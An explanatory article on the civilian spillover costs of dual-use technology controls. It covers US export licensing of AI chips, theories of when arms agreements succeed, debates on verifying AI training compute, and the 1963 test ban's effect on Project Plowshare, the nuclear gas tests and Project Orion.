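# The civilian costs of controls aimed at military technology, from the nuclear test ban to AI chips and compute limits

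## Dual-use technology and the civilian cost of controlling it

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. The same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb. When governments restrict a technology because of its military uses, the restriction usually affects civilians too. The 1963 nuclear test ban complicated American plans to dig harbours and release natural gas with nuclear explosives (Project Plowshare). Since 2022, US rules have limited which AI chips Chinese companies, including civilian ones, may buy. Laws and draft treaties now impose duties or bans based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model.

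A spillover cost is a loss that a control aimed at military use imposes on civilian users, sellers or researchers. Few controls avoid such costs, because few technologies are purely military or purely civilian. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that even a net for clearing debris from orbit closely resembles a weapon for catching satellites. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports, defines a dual-use item as one that has civil applications as well as applications for the military, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction (*"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*). The same provision also puts purely civilian items under the export rules, so a firm that has never dealt with an army can still need a licence.

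### Bans for everyone and denials to some

A treaty that bans an activity requires each member state to give it up at home, including its civilian uses, in return for the others doing the same. Under an export control, a government denies goods, software or know-how to some buyers but not others. Its own citizens keep the technology, and the losses fall on the refused buyers and on the companies that would have sold to them. Some treaties ban only the military use of a technology. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons but lets them enrich uranium for civilian use if they accept international inspection.

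*The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023) sorts the history into four approaches: one country tries to keep a technology to itself; it shares with allies and withholds from adversaries; supplier countries agree on what to withhold; or all the states concerned, including buyers, agree on acceptable uses and ways to check them. Gallagher, Rand and colleagues conclude that denial slowed determined states but rarely stopped them, and that it pushed them to develop their own versions. Cooperative arrangements were weaker than some governments wanted, but they lasted longer and had lower costs. This is a historical judgement, and they do not estimate the costs in money. They add that a large civilian market makes denial harder, because private firms invest their own money in the technology and an adversary can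 buy the results on the open market.

### How an export licence works

An export licence is government permission that a seller must get before sending a controlled item abroad or to a listed user. In the United States the exporter applies to BIS, which has nine days for an initial review and can then refer the application to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, which have 30 days to respond. Each department makes its own recommendation to approve the application, deny it or return it without action, according to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office. Disagreements go to an interagency committee and, if necessary, to a higher one. BIS must resolve the case or send it to the president within 90 days, not counting time the applicant spends answering questions.

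The rules also set how sceptically officials approach an application. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each one on its facts. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve. This presumption applies, for example, to any item on the national-security list that would make a direct and significant contribution to China's military (Congressional Research Service, 2020). It also applies to many companies on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence for US goods. Administrations apply it very differently. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 counts more than 2,100 licences for listed companies under President Biden and only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. The periods are unequal, and BIS had an interest in the contrast, but the difference in length does not explain a gap that wide.

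A licence exception lets an exporter ship without applying for a licence if it meets set conditions. A related programme clears particular buyers in advance. BIS removed three facilities in China from it at the end of 2025, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier. An end-use control can require a licence for any item, depending on what the buyer will do with it. BIS guidance on nuclear end uses, for example, covers everything under the export rules, including the most ordinary goods, once the exporter knows of a prohibited use or BIS gives notice of one.

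Officials rarely deny an application outright. In fiscal 2023 BIS denied 2 percent of 37,943 applications, Marine Link reported, and Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* puts the share approved at 85 percent. BIS presumably returned the remaining 13 percent or so without action.

### What civilians can lose

The most serious side effect of a control is a foreclosed use, meaning a civilian use that the control prevented. It is also the hardest to see, because it leaves no sales or invoices to count.

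Lost sales are easier to document. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, reports a survey of 31 US technology exporters in early 2026. About 54 percent of respondents had lost business or contracts to licensing delays, and 88 percent had foreign competitors with comparable products. When a comparable product exists, the buyer often gets one anyway, and the American seller bears most of the loss.

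Delay and paperwork cost exporters money even when a license is approved. Of the same exporters, 42 percent paid to hold stock while they waited, 35 percent paid lawyers or consultants, and 12 percent paid late penalties. Some hired law firms with personal connections at BIS to learn where an application stood, which is harder for a small company to do. BIS reports an average wait of 62 days for about 30,500 applications in 2025, up from 38 days in fiscal 2023 but inside the 90-day limit. In the CSIS survey, 56 percent of firms reported averages above 180 days. These figures can both be accurate, because the official average covers every kind of export and leaves out pending applications, while two-thirds of the surveyed firms are in semiconductors, and several said that applications for China were at the last stage awaiting a policy decision. Applications fell by about a fifth, so volume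 cannot explain the slowdown. Staffing may be a factor. GAO found that the arm of BIS that reviews applications had 217 funded positions in fiscal 2013 and 218 in fiscal 2024, while its work expanded.

Some controls apply only to products above a performance threshold, so sellers sometimes weaken a product to keep it just below the threshold, as chipmakers did for the Chinese market after 2022. A hospital or a games studio then gets the same weakened product as a weapons laboratory.

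Controls may also deter research. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn that governments may respond to the military use of AI with publication blackouts, travel limits on researchers and export controls on software and algorithms. Controls on hardware already exist, but these other measures are a forecast, and the paper doesn't count papers withheld or projects dropped.

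Finally, a control aimed at one country can deny or delay goods to others. Licences to ship chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took 76 days on average in the first half of 2025, according to industry data in Transport Topics. BIS also closed what it regards as a loophole, an arrangement that let chip factories in China with South Korean and Taiwanese owners receive American equipment without a licence. Those owners need licences because of a dispute between the United States and China.

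### Why the costs are hard to attribute

The civilian cost of a control is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. A project cancelled after a control arrives may have been cancelled because of high costs, public opposition or a cheaper rival. The low denial rate does not show that controls prevent few sales, because exporters who expect a refusal do not apply, and several firms told CSIS that they had stopped pursuing certain deals altogether. Among the firms that gave a figure, 76 percent had more than $10 million in exports delayed, but some of those goods will eventually ship, so the delayed amounts overstate the lost sales.

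The people best placed to know what the controls cost also have a stake in the answer. CSIS surveyed firms through industry associations whose members want faster licensing, and it admits that firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply. One firm reported $6.5 billion in delayed exports, which CSIS treats as an extreme outlier. US law requires BIS, which administers the controls, to describe how they affect American technological leadership. BIS calls the effect positive and cites AI partnership deals in the Gulf, but it doesn't estimate lost sales.

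Three questions help separate the losses a control caused from those that merely followed it. Would the civilian use have happened without the control? Was there a substitute? Who bore the loss?

An invented example shows how the answers combine. Suppose a control blocks a civilian use worth $100 million a year. Engineers and investors had doubts about the idea, so it had only a 30 percent chance of going ahead anyway. Users can also turn to other products that replace 60 percent of its value. The expected loss is then

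$100 million × 0.30 × (1 − 0.60) = $12 million a year.

Quoting the full $100 million overstates the loss eightfold. But the result depends heavily on the two fractions. If the same use had a 90 percent chance of going ahead and substitutes replaced only 10 percent of its value, the expected loss would be $81 million. Most disputes over spillover costs are about these fractions, which nobody can measure directly.

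The $12 million is also a total, so it doesn't show how the losses are distributed. If customers switch to a foreign supplier, they may lose little, while the domestic seller loses the whole sale and the foreign one gains it. A finance ministry counting domestic losses would therefore reach a different figure from an economist counting everyone's.

### When states can agree on limits

Whether a control can spare civilians depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe describe dual-use technology by two properties, in a theory of why states manage to limit some weapons by agreement but not others.

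Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. The criteria are its physical features, how far military and civilian development overlap, its patterns of deployment and how fast someone could convert it from one use to the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo vessel carries, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. The criteria are the variety of its uses and its marginal cost, scored separately for the military and civilian sides.

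States need closer monitoring to catch cheating on a treaty when the military and civilian versions of a technology are hard to tell apart. Monitoring reveals more when the technology is widely used. Inspectors who visit a civilian drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones could learn about valuable commercial designs and the industrial base that the host country would rely on in a war.

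Vaynman and Volpe tested this on all 24 technologies that states have used as distinct weapons or weapon platforms in the modern era. Some changed character over time, so there are 29 episodes in total.

| Technology | Episodes | Examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish, narrow use | 2 | Long-range rockets after 1970; early satellites | Agreements, with few obstacles from the technology |
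| Hard to distinguish, narrow use | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology; rockets before 1970 | Intrusive inspections for nuclear and chemical; no deal on early rockets |
| Easy to distinguish, wide use | 16 | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Mostly agreements with limited inspections or none |
| Hard to distinguish, wide use | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, satellites after 1970 | No agreements, except a ban on biological weapons without verification |

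They call the last group the "dead zone". Monitoring in this group works only if it is intrusive, and intrusive monitoring exposes too much for states to accept. The superpowers' talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to ban the American Space Shuttle as a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian uses of space.

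Soviet civilian and military rockets became easier to tell apart over time. A proposed missile freeze in 1964 failed partly because the two kinds shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, only the military rockets were in hardened silos. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

The evidence is good but less tidy than the table. Vaynman and Volpe count 23 of the 29 episodes as strong support, by their own coding, and they present technology as one influence among several. They give modern biological technology and chemical technology identical scores: hard to distinguish, narrow military use, wide civilian use. Yet they place biology in the dead zone and chemistry outside it. That matches how the two treaties turned out, but the scores alone cannot explain the difference. Their set also excludes components such as microprocessors,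 support functions such as cryptology, and means of production, so encryption, computers and AI chips are not among the cases that support the theory. Most such technologies would have scored as hard to distinguish and widely used, and would have had no treaties, but Vaynman and Volpe concede that states had little to gain from mutual restraint there anyway.

The theory is about agreement between states, but it has implications for civilians. A treaty can limit warships and leave freighters alone if observers can tell them apart. When military and civilian uses of a technology look the same, governments that insist on control have to accept cheating, inspect civilian industry or restrict the civilian use along with the military one.

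### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to land in the dead zone. The difference between a military system and a civilian one would be hidden in its code, and both armies and businesses would use AI so widely that no state would let a rival inspect it. They suggest that states regulate behaviour instead of capability, but accept that states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, similarly rates civilian and military AI "inseparable". Gallagher and colleagues thought in 2023 that the most powerful interested parties would regard denial-based controls on AI as neither feasible nor desirable. Washington had begun to restrict AI chips some months earlier. Those restrictions conflict with the 2023 report less than they seem to, because it also holds that denial mostly fails for software but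 can work on hardware that passes through a few suppliers.

Later writers have mostly taken up that distinction. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, written at OpenAI, agrees that general-purpose AI models are highly integrated and fairly hard to distinguish, but finds that distinguishability varies over a model's development. Computing power is the most promising input for separating civilian from military uses, though a cluster used for climate modeling can also simulate a military campaign. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, describes researcher Mauricio Baker's argument that checks on chips could make verification no harder than what nuclear inspectors have already handled.

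*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) concedes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but argues that superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than whole national militaries, is an exception. Developing it would require the largest data centres, which outsiders can see, and no economy yet depends on it. The paper notes that this argument weakens if developers learn to spread training over many sites or to train with much less computing.

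Daley (2026) is more doubtful in *Proving the Negative*, which places large training clusters between missile silos, which are comparatively easy to observe and to tell from civilian sites, and biotechnology, which is hard to tell apart and woven into ordinary industry. Monitors can watch a cluster's power use and its thousands of chips, but the same machines may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who checks the length of one training run could also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power and how a leading company organises its work. *The Manhattan Trap* proposes keeping superintelligence training away from the machines that run military AI, which would ease the problem but would not protect commercial secrets. Daley wants monitoring systems that reveal only whether a run complied, but regards it as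 conjecture whether anyone can build one that holds up against a hostile state.

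## Nuclear explosives for digging and gas, and the 1963 test ban

Vaynman and Volpe classify nuclear technology as hard to separate into military and civilian uses. Nuclear explosives are the extreme case, because a charge that can dig a harbour is also a bomb. From 1957 to the mid-1970s, the United States looked for civilian uses for them under Project Plowshare. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that built the country's nuclear weapons and promoted nuclear power, set off 35 explosives in 27 Plowshare tests between 1961 and 1973, according to Pell (2023), in *"Peaceful" nuclear explosives*. Detonations for civilian purposes, such as digging or releasing gas, are called peaceful nuclear explosions.

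The idea came largely from the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. Harold Brown, a physicist there, began thinking about using nuclear explosives to dig canals during the Suez crisis of 1956, and the laboratory's director, Edward Teller, became Plowshare's most vocal advocate. Their motives were mixed. Ernest Graves, an Army engineer who directed the Nuclear Cratering Group at Livermore, later said there was "no question" that the laboratory's civilian scientists conceived of Plowshare as a way to keep testing going.

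The programme never produced a harbour, canal or gas field. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 restricted the digging projects but not the gas projects, so what happened to the gas projects gives some idea of how the digging projects might have fared without the treaty.

### How the explosions worked

An underground nuclear explosion turns the nearby rock into hot gas under very high pressure. If the charge is near the surface, the gas throws the ground above it up and outwards, leaving a crater. The gas also breaks through the surface and carries some radioactivity with it. Designers could reduce the amount by getting more of the energy from fusion and less from fission, but they could not eliminate it.

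The width of a crater grows roughly with the cube root of the explosive yield. The AEC's Sedan test of 1962 had a yield of 104 kilotons (104,000 tons of TNT) and left a crater 396 metres wide. The Cabriolet test of 1968 had a yield of 2.3 kilotons and left a crater 110 metres wide, according to Keiner's *Deep Cut* (2020), a history of the American plans for a second canal across Central America. Sedan was 45 times as powerful, and its crater was 3.6 times as wide, which is about the cube root of 45. The ground was harder at Cabriolet, so the close match is partly coincidence. Under the rule, doubling the width takes about eight times the yield, and some of the planned projects needed charges of a megaton (1,000 kilotons).

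To dig a channel, engineers planned to fire a row of charges at once so that the craters would merge into a ditch. Graves explains in the Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the method saved money only if the blast left a finished hole of the right depth, with no loose rock for machines to clear. *Nuclear Excavation of a Sea-Level Isthmian Canal* (1964) estimated that the method could cut digging costs by up to 90 percent and the total cost of a canal by about 65 percent.

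The gas from a deeper explosion cannot break through to the surface. The explosion leaves a cavity, and the roof falls in to form a tall column of broken rock, called a chimney, with cracks running into the rock around it. Gas companies hoped that natural gas locked in dense rock would seep through the cracks into the chimney, where a well could collect it. Containment sometimes failed. Plowshare's first test, Gnome, a 3-kiloton shot 361 metres down in New Mexican salt, vented radiation from the shaft within minutes.

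### A harbour in Alaska

The AEC's first large scheme, Project Chariot, was a plan to blast a harbour at Cape Thompson in Alaska. ENR, a construction trade magazine, describes a design with four 100-kiloton bombs for the entrance channel and two one-megaton bombs for a basin more than a mile long. Pell counts five devices rather than six, but both sources put the total at 2.4 megatons. The AEC later switched to smaller charges.

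The Inupiat village of Point Hope was 48 kilometres from the site, and its people hunted caribou on the land, but AEC officials called it a wasteland far from any habitation. The villagers set up a council and wrote letters of protest. Biologists at the University of Alaska complained that nobody had planned an ecological assessment, and the AEC then paid for one. Its 42 studies traced radioactivity from lichens to the caribou that ate them, and then to the people who ate the caribou.

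Sedan, fired in Nevada in July 1962, was meant to show how well nuclear explosives could dig. It moved 12 million tons of earth but deposited nearly five times as much fallout on and near the test site as the AEC had expected. ENR reports that radioactive dust from a Nevada test that year travelled much farther than predicted, and that the AEC effectively cancelled Chariot the following month, before the test ban existed.

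### The debris clause

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It permits them underground unless the explosion causes "radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the state that conducts it. The clause applies to peaceful explosions as well as weapons tests.

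The treaty does not define how much debris counts as present. According to the National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013), some American officials foresaw the problem, but the negotiators did not discuss it before signing. The Soviet government then took the clause to cover only radioactive particles that crossed a border, while the American government included gases.

During the Senate hearings, Kennedy administration officials said that digging a canal would require amending the treaty but that suitably designed digging experiments could go ahead. The Foreign Relations Committee concluded that the treaty would not seriously inhibit Plowshare. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, told senators that the treaty would prohibit a test if enough debris crossed the testing country's border to show that it came from a recent explosion there. His definition did not consider whether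 the debris was harmful.

### The dispute of 1964

By the following spring the AEC wanted a different standard. An interagency committee had to review every test that might break the treaty, and its members could not agree on what "present" meant. U. Alexis Johnson described the disagreement to the White House in his *Memorandum From the Deputy Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs*.

The AEC argued for a health-based minimum. American, Soviet and international radiation guides all specified concentrations below which a radioactive substance counted as not present, and these were far below the level that might begin to endanger health. The AEC also had a precedent in Antarctica, where the United States ran a reactor at McMurdo Station that released tiny amounts of radioactivity, within the health limits, although the Antarctic Treaty forbids the disposal of radioactive waste there.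 Soviet representatives had visited the reactor. Since the test ban set no numerical limit, the AEC said, lawyers could apply the ordinary principle that the law ignores trifles. On this reading, many crater tests were legal and the treaty would not need amending for years.

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which Congress had set up in 1961, read the clause literally and pointed out that the text made no exception for small amounts. If another country detected American debris, the Soviet Union could accuse the United States of breaking its first major arms agreement with Moscow, and later American promises would carry less weight. A small AEC device called Pike had already leaked in Nevada on 13 March 1964, and the Soviet news agency had commented on it. The president's national security adviser told him that there was no evidence debris had left the country, but that some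 might have crossed into Mexico.

ACDA also warned that official American records from 1963 contradicted the AEC's reading. The annex listing them is lost, but Seaborg's Senate testimony would have been an obvious entry. The AEC had the better argument about the treaty's purpose, which was partly to stop contamination, but ACDA was on firmer ground about its wording. Ten years later, an interagency study group of the National Security Council raised another problem with a health-based minimum, which was that it would have applied equally to weapons tests.

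The literal reading also became stricter as detection improved, although the treaty's wording stayed the same. In his 1969 *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission*, Seaborg told President Nixon that instruments could now detect a single radioactive atom in a roomful of air. He warned that an overly restrictive interpretation would "foreclose" digging experiments and projects, including a proposed harbour in Western Australia. He added that on a narrow reading the Soviet Union had broken the treaty about 25 times.

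### Crater tests under the treaty

The dispute delayed the crater tests and made them fewer and smaller. Palanquin, in 1965, was the first to cause serious trouble. It unexpectedly produced a crater, sent debris about 2,500 metres above it and released more radiation than predicted. The debris nearly drifted across the Canadian border.

The AEC planned six more shots, beginning with Cabriolet in the spring of 1966. President Johnson postponed Cabriolet that year because he feared it would violate the treaty and upset talks with Moscow on the spread of nuclear weapons. He postponed it again in February 1967, when 21 countries were meeting in Mexico City to ban nuclear weapons from Latin America. According to the State Department's *Notes of Meeting*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk asked whether the test made sense only if later shots infringed the treaty. His objection was strong because the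 experiments were worthless unless somebody eventually dug a canal, and everyone agreed that digging one would require amending the treaty.

Johnson approved Cabriolet for January 1968. The AEC had to fire it after the State of the Union address and before the Nevada grazing season, on a day when the wind was blowing away from Mexico. A snowstorm then kept detectable debris out of Canada. In March the AEC fired Buggy, five charges buried 46 metres deep and 46 metres apart, which opened a ditch about 270 metres long, 90 metres wide and 24 metres deep. Representative Chet Holifield, a supporter in Congress, compared it to a miniature canal. Schooner followed in December, and radioactivity escaped from the test site. The AEC wanted to fire the 170-kiloton Sturtevant next, but the Nixon administration let the season's suitable weather pass in early 1970. According to *The Nuclear Testing Program*,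 a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989), the government approved no more crater tests after Schooner.

In practice, the debris clause restricted the civilian programme more than the military one. Underground weapons tests in Nevada released fallout eight times between 1963 and 1966, though none of it was known to have crossed a border. Graves recalled more trouble with venting from "contained" shots than from the crater shots. Washington and Moscow tacitly agreed not to publicise each other's leaks, which were accidents that both sides had. A crater test was much harder to excuse because it released radioactivity on purpose, on a date the AEC had announced.

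### The canal study

The most sought-after project was a sea-level canal across Central America, which would have no locks to repair or defend. In 1964 Congress created a commission of five private citizens to study it, with a budget of $17.5 million. The commission spent most of it studying two thinly populated routes suited to nuclear digging, Route 17 in eastern Panama and Route 25 in Colombia.

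Drilling showed that about half of Route 17, some twenty miles, ran through clay shale, the rock whose landslides had troubled the builders of the first Panama Canal. Slopes blasted in clay shale would probably slump into the channel unless engineers made them much shallower, which required conventional digging and eliminated the savings from nuclear digging. AEC officials passed on Soviet assurances that explosions made such slopes more stable. Raymond Hill, the commission's expert on water engineering, replied that no nuclear crater was old enough to prove it. He later said of the commission's work on nuclear digging that "we proved the opposite of what we expected."

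Fallout forecasts also implied that up to 30,000 people might have to leave their homes. Panama's ambassador to Washington said experiments had not shown that anyone could control the radioactivity, and treaties drafted in 1967 would have given Panama a veto over nuclear methods. The economic case was weakening too, because shipyards had begun to build tankers so large that going round Africa cost less than paying tolls at Suez.

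In December 1970 the commission advised the government not to plan on nuclear digging being available. It recommended a conventional canal on Route 10, just west of the existing one, at a cost of $2.88 billion, but that canal was never built either.

This finding is good evidence that the nuclear canal had problems besides the treaty, but the treaty also contributed to the finding. The commission could not judge a technique that the AEC had not shown to work at full size, and the treaty was one reason the AEC had not done so. The AEC had tested a low-fallout device at 100 kilotons but never at the one megaton that the largest cuts required. More tests might have answered some of Hill's doubts, but tests in Nevada could not have removed the problems posed by Panama's geology.

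### Gas that nobody could sell

The gas tests did not depend on a lenient interpretation of the treaty. In 1969 Seaborg told Nixon that the treaty was no obstacle to the tests, because the AEC designed them to keep all their radioactivity underground.

| Test | Yield | Result | Radioactivity in the gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gasbuggy, New Mexico, December 1967 | 29 kilotons | Blast contained; gas of lower quality than before | Tritium (radioactive hydrogen) |
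| Rulison, Colorado, September 1969 | 40 kilotons | Blast contained; nearly 6 million cubic metres of gas in a month | Tritium |
| Rio Blanco, Colorado, May 1973 | Three charges of 33 kilotons | Three separate cavities instead of one; no gas in the top one | Caesium-137 and strontium-90 |

The explosions broke the rock more or less as planned, except at Rio Blanco. Before Gasbuggy, planners had predicted that the method would make 67 percent of the gas recoverable, seven times as much as conventional methods. But the blast contaminated the gas with tritium, which no filter could remove. A Livermore representative had said before the shot that the gas would need diluting with clean gas before general use. El Paso Natural Gas, the company behind Gasbuggy, never sold any. The AEC refused to let Austral Oil sell gas from Rulison, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused sales from Rio Blanco.

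Private companies bore much of the loss. They had agreed to pay 90 percent of Rulison's $6.5 million budget, and Austral spent nearly double the original estimate without earning anything. Companies paid 85 percent of Rio Blanco's $8.9 million. The Nevada National Security Site, the successor to the test site, puts total spending on the gas programme at about $82 million by 1974. Selling all the wells' recoverable gas over 25 years would have earned back only 15 to 40 percent of that, or about $12 million to $33 million.

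Project Ketch, another contained project, ended before any explosion took place. Columbia Gas wanted to create an underground gas store in a Pennsylvania state forest with a 24-kiloton explosion. Residents gathered 4,600 signatures against it and questioned officials for more than three and a half hours at a public forum in April 1968. Within three months, the company withdrew its application.

### Would the digging have gone ahead without the treaty?

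The gas programme was legal and had paying partners and strong demand, but it still failed because of radioactivity and local opposition. Excavation would have faced both problems in a worse form, since a crater shot releases radioactivity into the open air. This suggests that the treaty mostly stopped projects that would have failed anyway. The comparison is imperfect, however, since customers would have burned the tritium-contaminated gas in their homes, while ships could have used a canal once its radioactivity had decayed.

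The most direct official judgment comes from the National Security Council's study group, which wrote in 1974 that environmental concerns would probably have ruled out nuclear digging in the United States for the foreseeable future even without the treaty. The group had little reason to play down the treaty's effect, and it discussed the case for changing the treaty at length. But its judgment reflected conditions in 1974. The National Environmental Policy Act, which Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, required federal agencies to publish the likely environmental effects of major projects, and courts often halted projects whose sponsors had not complied. That law did not exist in 1965. It also did not stop every nuclear project, since Rio Blanco went ahead after the AEC published its statement. The group's judgment covered only digging inside the United States, so it does not settle the question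 for Panama or Australia.

The treaty was therefore most likely to have caused a loss between 1963 and 1969, and the evidence for those years is mixed. Opposition had ended Chariot before the treaty, and in 1968 it ended Ketch, a project the treaty allowed. The Vietnam War was also straining the AEC's budget. However, a railway company and the California highway department both wanted Project Carryall, a two-mile cut through the Bristol Mountains for a railway line and Interstate 40. ENR attributes its end in 1966 to worries about the test ban and to the deadline for choosing highway routes. Carryall is the clearest case of a digging project with real customers that the treaty helped to stop. But ordinary machinery was an easy substitute, and California used it to build the road.

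The 1964 estimate implies that nuclear digging would have saved 65 percent of the canal's $2.88 billion cost, or about $1.9 billion. That is a rough upper limit on the loss from not having a cheaper nuclear canal, because the government declined to build the canal at full price and so presumably thought it was worth less than that. If the nuclear canal had a one-in-ten chance without the treaty, the expected loss was under $190 million. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, but the clay shale and Panama's objections make a much higher one difficult to defend. Graves, who wanted the project to succeed, thought it could not have been done under the treaty and hoped that cleaner devices would persuade other countries to allow it. American officials considered amendments to the treaty, and the Soviet Union, which had a larger nuclear digging programme, pressed for them for years.

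### Project Orion

The treaty had a more direct effect on Project Orion, a civilian use of nuclear explosives unrelated to Plowshare. Orion was a plan for a spacecraft that would throw nuclear bombs out behind it and be pushed forward by the blasts. Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett described the idea at Los Alamos in 1955, and from 1958 a group under the physicist Theodore Taylor developed it at General Atomic in San Diego. *Death of a Project* (Dyson, 1965), written by one of Orion's physicists, is the main contemporary account of how the project ended.

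Orion's attraction was speed. A rocket accelerates by throwing material backwards, and the faster the exhaust, the less material it needs. Dyson put the limit on exhaust speed at about 4 kilometres per second for chemical rockets and about 8 for rockets heated by a nuclear reactor. Each time a mission's total change of speed increases by one exhaust speed, the starting weight multiplies by about three (more exactly 2.7). For a change of 16 kilometres per second, a chemical rocket must therefore weigh 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 times what it delivers, and a reactor rocket only 3 × 3 = 9 times. A hotter exhaust would be faster, but it would melt either engine. In Orion, the debris from each bomb would touch the ship so briefly that it did only surface damage, so the exhaust could be far hotter and faster. The team designed ships to carry eight people and 100 tons of payload to Mars and back. Saturn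 rockets would first lift the ship into space, and they accounted for more than half the estimated cost.

For Orion there was no argument about how much debris counted as present, because the treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space whatever their purpose. A ship of this kind could not fly, or even have a realistic test flight, unless the parties changed the treaty. Popular accounts therefore blame the treaty for ending the project. The San Diego Reader's *The Amazing San Diego Atomic Put Put Rocket* says the pact ended Orion, and The Wire Science calls geopolitics its death-knell. Dyson, who testified for the treaty in the Senate, told Retro Report much later that ratification "meant death to Orion."

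His 1965 article gives a less simple account and names four groups as responsible: the Defense Department, the heads of NASA, the promoters of the test ban and the scientific community. Orion's money trouble also began before the treaty. ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, paid for the first work but dropped it in 1960. Taylor then went to the Air Force, which by law could pay only for military projects. Its officers liked the idea of exploring planets but had to ask for money on military grounds, and the Pentagon refused every request to expand. Harold Brown, the physicist who had thought of digging canals with bombs, was one of the officials who turned them down.

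In 1963, the year of the treaty, NASA gave Orion a small study contract. The Air Force then said it would continue only if NASA made a serious contribution, and in December 1964 NASA declined. According to Dyson, NASA's leaders cared most about keeping the space programme popular, and they kept picturing a shipload of atomic bombs going off at once and wiping out half of Florida. He thought engineers could easily make that impossible. Orion had cost $10 million over seven years, and he estimated that a finished system would cost a few billion. That price would have given NASA a reason to refuse even without the treaty, though the treaty made refusing easier.

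The technical case was also weaker than Dyson made it sound. He wrote that nobody had seriously challenged the project's findings, but few outsiders had been able to, because the basic technical facts were secret until October 1964, two months before NASA's decision. The team never tested the system with a nuclear explosion. It flew models about a metre across, using chemical explosives, and the first two broke up before a third climbed to 100 feet. The models demonstrated the principle, but they couldn't show whether a full-sized ship would survive hundreds of nuclear blasts or protect its crew from them.

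Exempting Orion would also have been difficult. According to Discover's *The Grandest Rocket Ever*, the team's designs for the propelling charges included a kiloton bomb 13 inches across that focused its blast into a narrow jet, and nobody could separate work on the ship from work on bombs. To win over the Air Force, the team had also proposed a fleet of 4,000-ton ships armed with 25-megaton warheads. An inspector could not have told a test of Orion's engine from a weapons test, so allowing engine tests would have allowed weapons tests too.

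The case that the treaty foreclosed a civilian use is still stronger for Orion than for the canal, because the treaty banned Orion outright and no other engine then under development offered the same mix of speed and payload. But NASA, the only agency with a civilian reason to buy the ship, declined, and no government has since sent people to another planet by other means.

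## Attempts to exempt peaceful nuclear explosions, 1968 to 1996

By the end of the 1960s American officials were losing interest in peaceful nuclear explosions while Soviet officials were becoming more interested. The two governments also switched positions on whether arms control should make an exception for them. In 1958 a senior Soviet delegate at a Geneva conference had called the American program, Plowshare, a cover for weapons tests. From 1969 Soviet diplomats asked Washington to relax the 1963 test ban so that their engineers could dig a canal. Attempts to keep civilian explosions legal continued until 1996, but failed partly because few customers wanted the explosions and partly because nobody could fire one without learning something useful about weapons.

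### The promise in Article V

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids members without nuclear weapons to have nuclear explosives, even for digging or mining. Article V was meant to compensate them by requiring members to make the "potential benefits from any peaceful applications of nuclear explosions" available to these states without discrimination. A state could obtain the service from a nuclear power directly or through an international body. The charge for the device would be as low as possible and exclude development costs.

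*The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* (Nordyke, 2000), a history published by the Livermore laboratory, says that the United States suggested the article to win over reluctant countries such as India, Argentina and Brazil. But India never joined the treaty, and Argentina and Brazil stayed out until the 1990s. Industrialised countries also wanted the benefits of peaceful explosions. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who chaired the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civilian nuclear plants, recalled that they feared falling behind the nuclear powers commercially.

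No country ever received an explosion under Article V. The IAEA opened an office to deal with such explosions in 1975, and an advisory group of governments worked until 1977 on the agreement the article called for. The group produced a list of principles and four possible legal forms for the agreement. In 1976 the agency sent a mission to Egypt, where officials were considering a channel from the Mediterranean to the Qattara Depression, a low-lying desert basin. According to the IAEA's *Activities of the International Atomic Energy Agency Relevant to Article V* (1995), Egypt did not ask for an explosion, and the agency received no other requests.

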